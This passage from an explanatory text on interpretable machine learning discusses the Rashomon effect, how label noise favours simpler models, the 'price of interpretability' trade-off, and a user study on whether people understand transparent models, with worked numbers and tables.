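Rudin and colleagues argue that ties like this are normal for noisy tables. Their main example is a credit dataset that the scoring company FICO released for a contest on explaining black boxes. The organisers assumed that no model could be both accurate and readable. The data describe people's credit histories and whether they defaulted on a loan:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
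|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Sparse additive model without interactions | 72.4% | 0.791 |
| Optimal tree with seven leaves | about 72% | |

For most of these models, accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test folds. The table is good evidence that the black boxes have no large lead, but it can't rule out a difference of half a point.

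The models scored similarly but relied on the variables to different degrees. When the researchers shuffled an outside agency's risk estimate, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18% and the logistic regression's by 2%. When they shuffled the variable for the burden of revolving debt, the losses rose by 3% and 23%, respectively. A variable-importance chart from one accurate model is therefore weak evidence of what drives behaviour.

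The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within a small margin, such as one percentage point, of the best one. Programs can now list the whole set for small decision trees, so an analyst can search it for one that also satisfies a monotonic constraint or avoids a sensitive question.

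Some of these models should be simple if every complex model has a simple one close to it. Models here are points in a space, where nearby models make similar predictions. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, and the Rashomon set has room for 50 balls of radius δ that don't overlap, then each ball contains at least one simple model, so at least 50 simple models predict well. A larger set has room for more balls, which raises this minimum.

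This argument assumes that there is always a simple model close to the complex one. Rudin and colleagues support the assumption by noting that a boosted model is equivalent to one deeper tree, and that shallow trees can approximate deep ones. How shallow those trees can be is an empirical question, as the example of smooth effects shows. Rudin and colleagues also concede that imitating a particular complex model with a simple one usually reduces accuracy. In practice, an analyst has to fit the simple model and test it.

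### How noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, offer an explanation for why large Rashomon sets are common. Their argument begins with random errors in the outcome. If chance flips each yes/no outcome with probability ρ, a model whose error was L now has an error of

L′ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L.

Each prediction is either right or wrong, so the variance of the error is L′(1 − L′). With L = 10% and no flips, the variance is 0.09. If 20% of outcomes are flipped, the error rises to 26% and the variance to 0.192. The theorem holds when outcomes are flipped independently with the same probability, below one half, at least one model beats chance, and the score is plain accuracy. The researchers prove similar results for flips that are more common in some groups or near the boundary between predicted outcomes.

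Higher variance makes training scores less trustworthy. For *n* training cases and a finite Rashomon set of R models, with probability at least 1 − δ (here a small chance of failure), every model in the set satisfies

true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) ln(R/δ) + √((2σ²/n) ln(R/δ)),

where σ² is the largest variance in the set. With 1,000 respondents, 10,000 good models and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is 5.5 percentage points if σ² is 0.09 and 7.7 if it is 0.192. These are upper limits, and the actual gap may be much smaller.

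The next step depends on the analyst noticing the overfitting in validation and switching to simpler models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this step on four datasets by adding noise and choosing the depth of a greedy tree by cross-validation. The best depth fell as the noise increased.

Good models also make up a larger share of simpler model classes, because the number of bad models grows so quickly with complexity. With ten yes/no questions, there are 40 possible trees with one split and 12,960 full trees with two levels. The proof for trees assumes that the predictors are yes/no, that leaves classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that some predictors are too poor to produce a good tree by themselves. In the researchers' experiments, the share of good models fell as complexity increased on all 19 datasets.

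An invented survey shows how noise can change which model predicts best. It covers 20 equally large groups of people, and one question divides them into two halves of ten groups. In one half the true answer is yes for nine groups and no for the tenth, and in the other half it is the reverse. A simple model predicts the most common answer in each half, and a detailed model predicts the most common answer in each group. Noise flips answers in both the training and the test data. This is their expected accuracy:

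| Answers flipped | Training respondents per group | Simple model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| 20% | 5 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| 30% | 5 | 65.7% | 63.5% |
| 40% | 5 | 56.0% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 25 | 66.0% | 69.3% |

Without noise, the detailed model leads by ten points. Its lead falls to 2.5 points at 20% noise, and at 30% the simple model is ahead, because five noisy answers are often too few to identify a group's true answer. In the last row, with the same noise but five times as many respondents, the detailed model leads again. Whether noise favours the simple model therefore depends on the amount of data, which may be why boosted trees' lead over logits grew with sample size in the large travel benchmark.

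The theory is also less informative about readability than the paper's title might suggest. When Semenova and colleagues added noise, cross-validation also chose fewer trees for the boosted models, but a boosted model with 50 trees is still a black box, even if it is simpler than one with 500. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. Their results for yes/no outcomes cover only the share of correct predictions, so two models that tie on that measure could still differ in log-loss.

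Rudin and colleagues accept that models may not predict equally well when a complicated rule produces outcomes without noise. The experiments on gambles come closer to this than most surveys do, because averaging many people's choices removes much of the noise. In those experiments, an unrestricted network predicted choices better than the established theories did.

### The price of interpretability

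Other researchers treat simplicity as something with a measurable cost. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, define it as a constrained problem:

minimise c(m) subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ.

Here c(m) is the error of model *m*, L(m) is its complexity and ℓ is the most complexity the reader will accept. Complexity is the number of steps it takes to build the model from nothing, which is the number of predictors with a nonzero weight for a linear model and the number of splits for a tree. Solving the problem for each value of ℓ gives a curve that shows how much each extra step reduces the error.

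One of their examples predicts a child's age from height and weight, both on standardised scales. The best model has coefficients of 2.12 for height and −0.94 for weight, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Their figures imply that the best model with height alone has an error of 0.42, so dropping weight raises the error by 0.17.

Bertsimas and colleagues also argue that the order of explanation matters, not just the number of steps. If the explanation of the full model starts with height, the error falls from 2.04 with no predictors to 1.13 and then to 0.25. If it starts with body weight, the error first rises to 4.74, because the negative coefficient on body weight makes sense only once the reader knows the child's height. Similarly, two trees with three splits each and the same error can differ in how useful the first split is on its own.

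Lowering ℓ can never improve accuracy on the training data, because a higher ℓ only adds models to choose from. On held-out data, lowering ℓ can leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it, as in the noisy rows of the invented survey. A formal trade-off is therefore compatible with the ties that Rudin and colleagues report.

Black-box models still predict better than transparent ones in many held-out comparisons. Boosted trees outperformed the linear and additive models on most TabArena datasets. They also outperformed logits on most travel surveys, even after researchers fixed the faulty splits. Rudin and colleagues reply that large differences are so uncommon on tabular data that researchers have had to assemble special collections of hard datasets to find them.

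### Do people understand simple models better?

A transparent model is useful only if people can understand it. Bell and colleagues tested this with two transparent and two black-box kinds of model, using the pupils' data and house prices in Washington state. In one task, participants saw the profile of a pupil or a house and were asked to predict how the model would classify it. In another, they saw the model's output and were asked to name the predictor that contributed most to it. Some participants who were given a black-box model also saw a chart of each predictor's contribution.

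The transparent models and the black boxes showed no statistically significant difference, though participants with a black box had the best average results on both the pupil and house tasks. One reason was that people misread the simple models. When asked for the most important predictor in a decision tree, they often named the one at the top, whether or not that was correct. More information about a model also confused some participants.

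This result seriously challenges the idea that a short tree is self-explanatory. Anyone who follows a tree diagram correctly gets the model's exact output, so predicting the output should have been easy. But with 160 observations per group, finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the models were equally easy to understand.

The tasks also measured whether people could anticipate a model's behaviour, which Bell and colleagues distinguish from knowing how it works. A person might correctly guess a black box's output for ten typical pupils and have no way to discover that it gives an absurd one for an eleventh. An analyst can check every path in a printed tree before anyone uses it, as the travel researchers did when they spotted a cost weight with the wrong sign. The tasks didn't test whether participants could find such errors.
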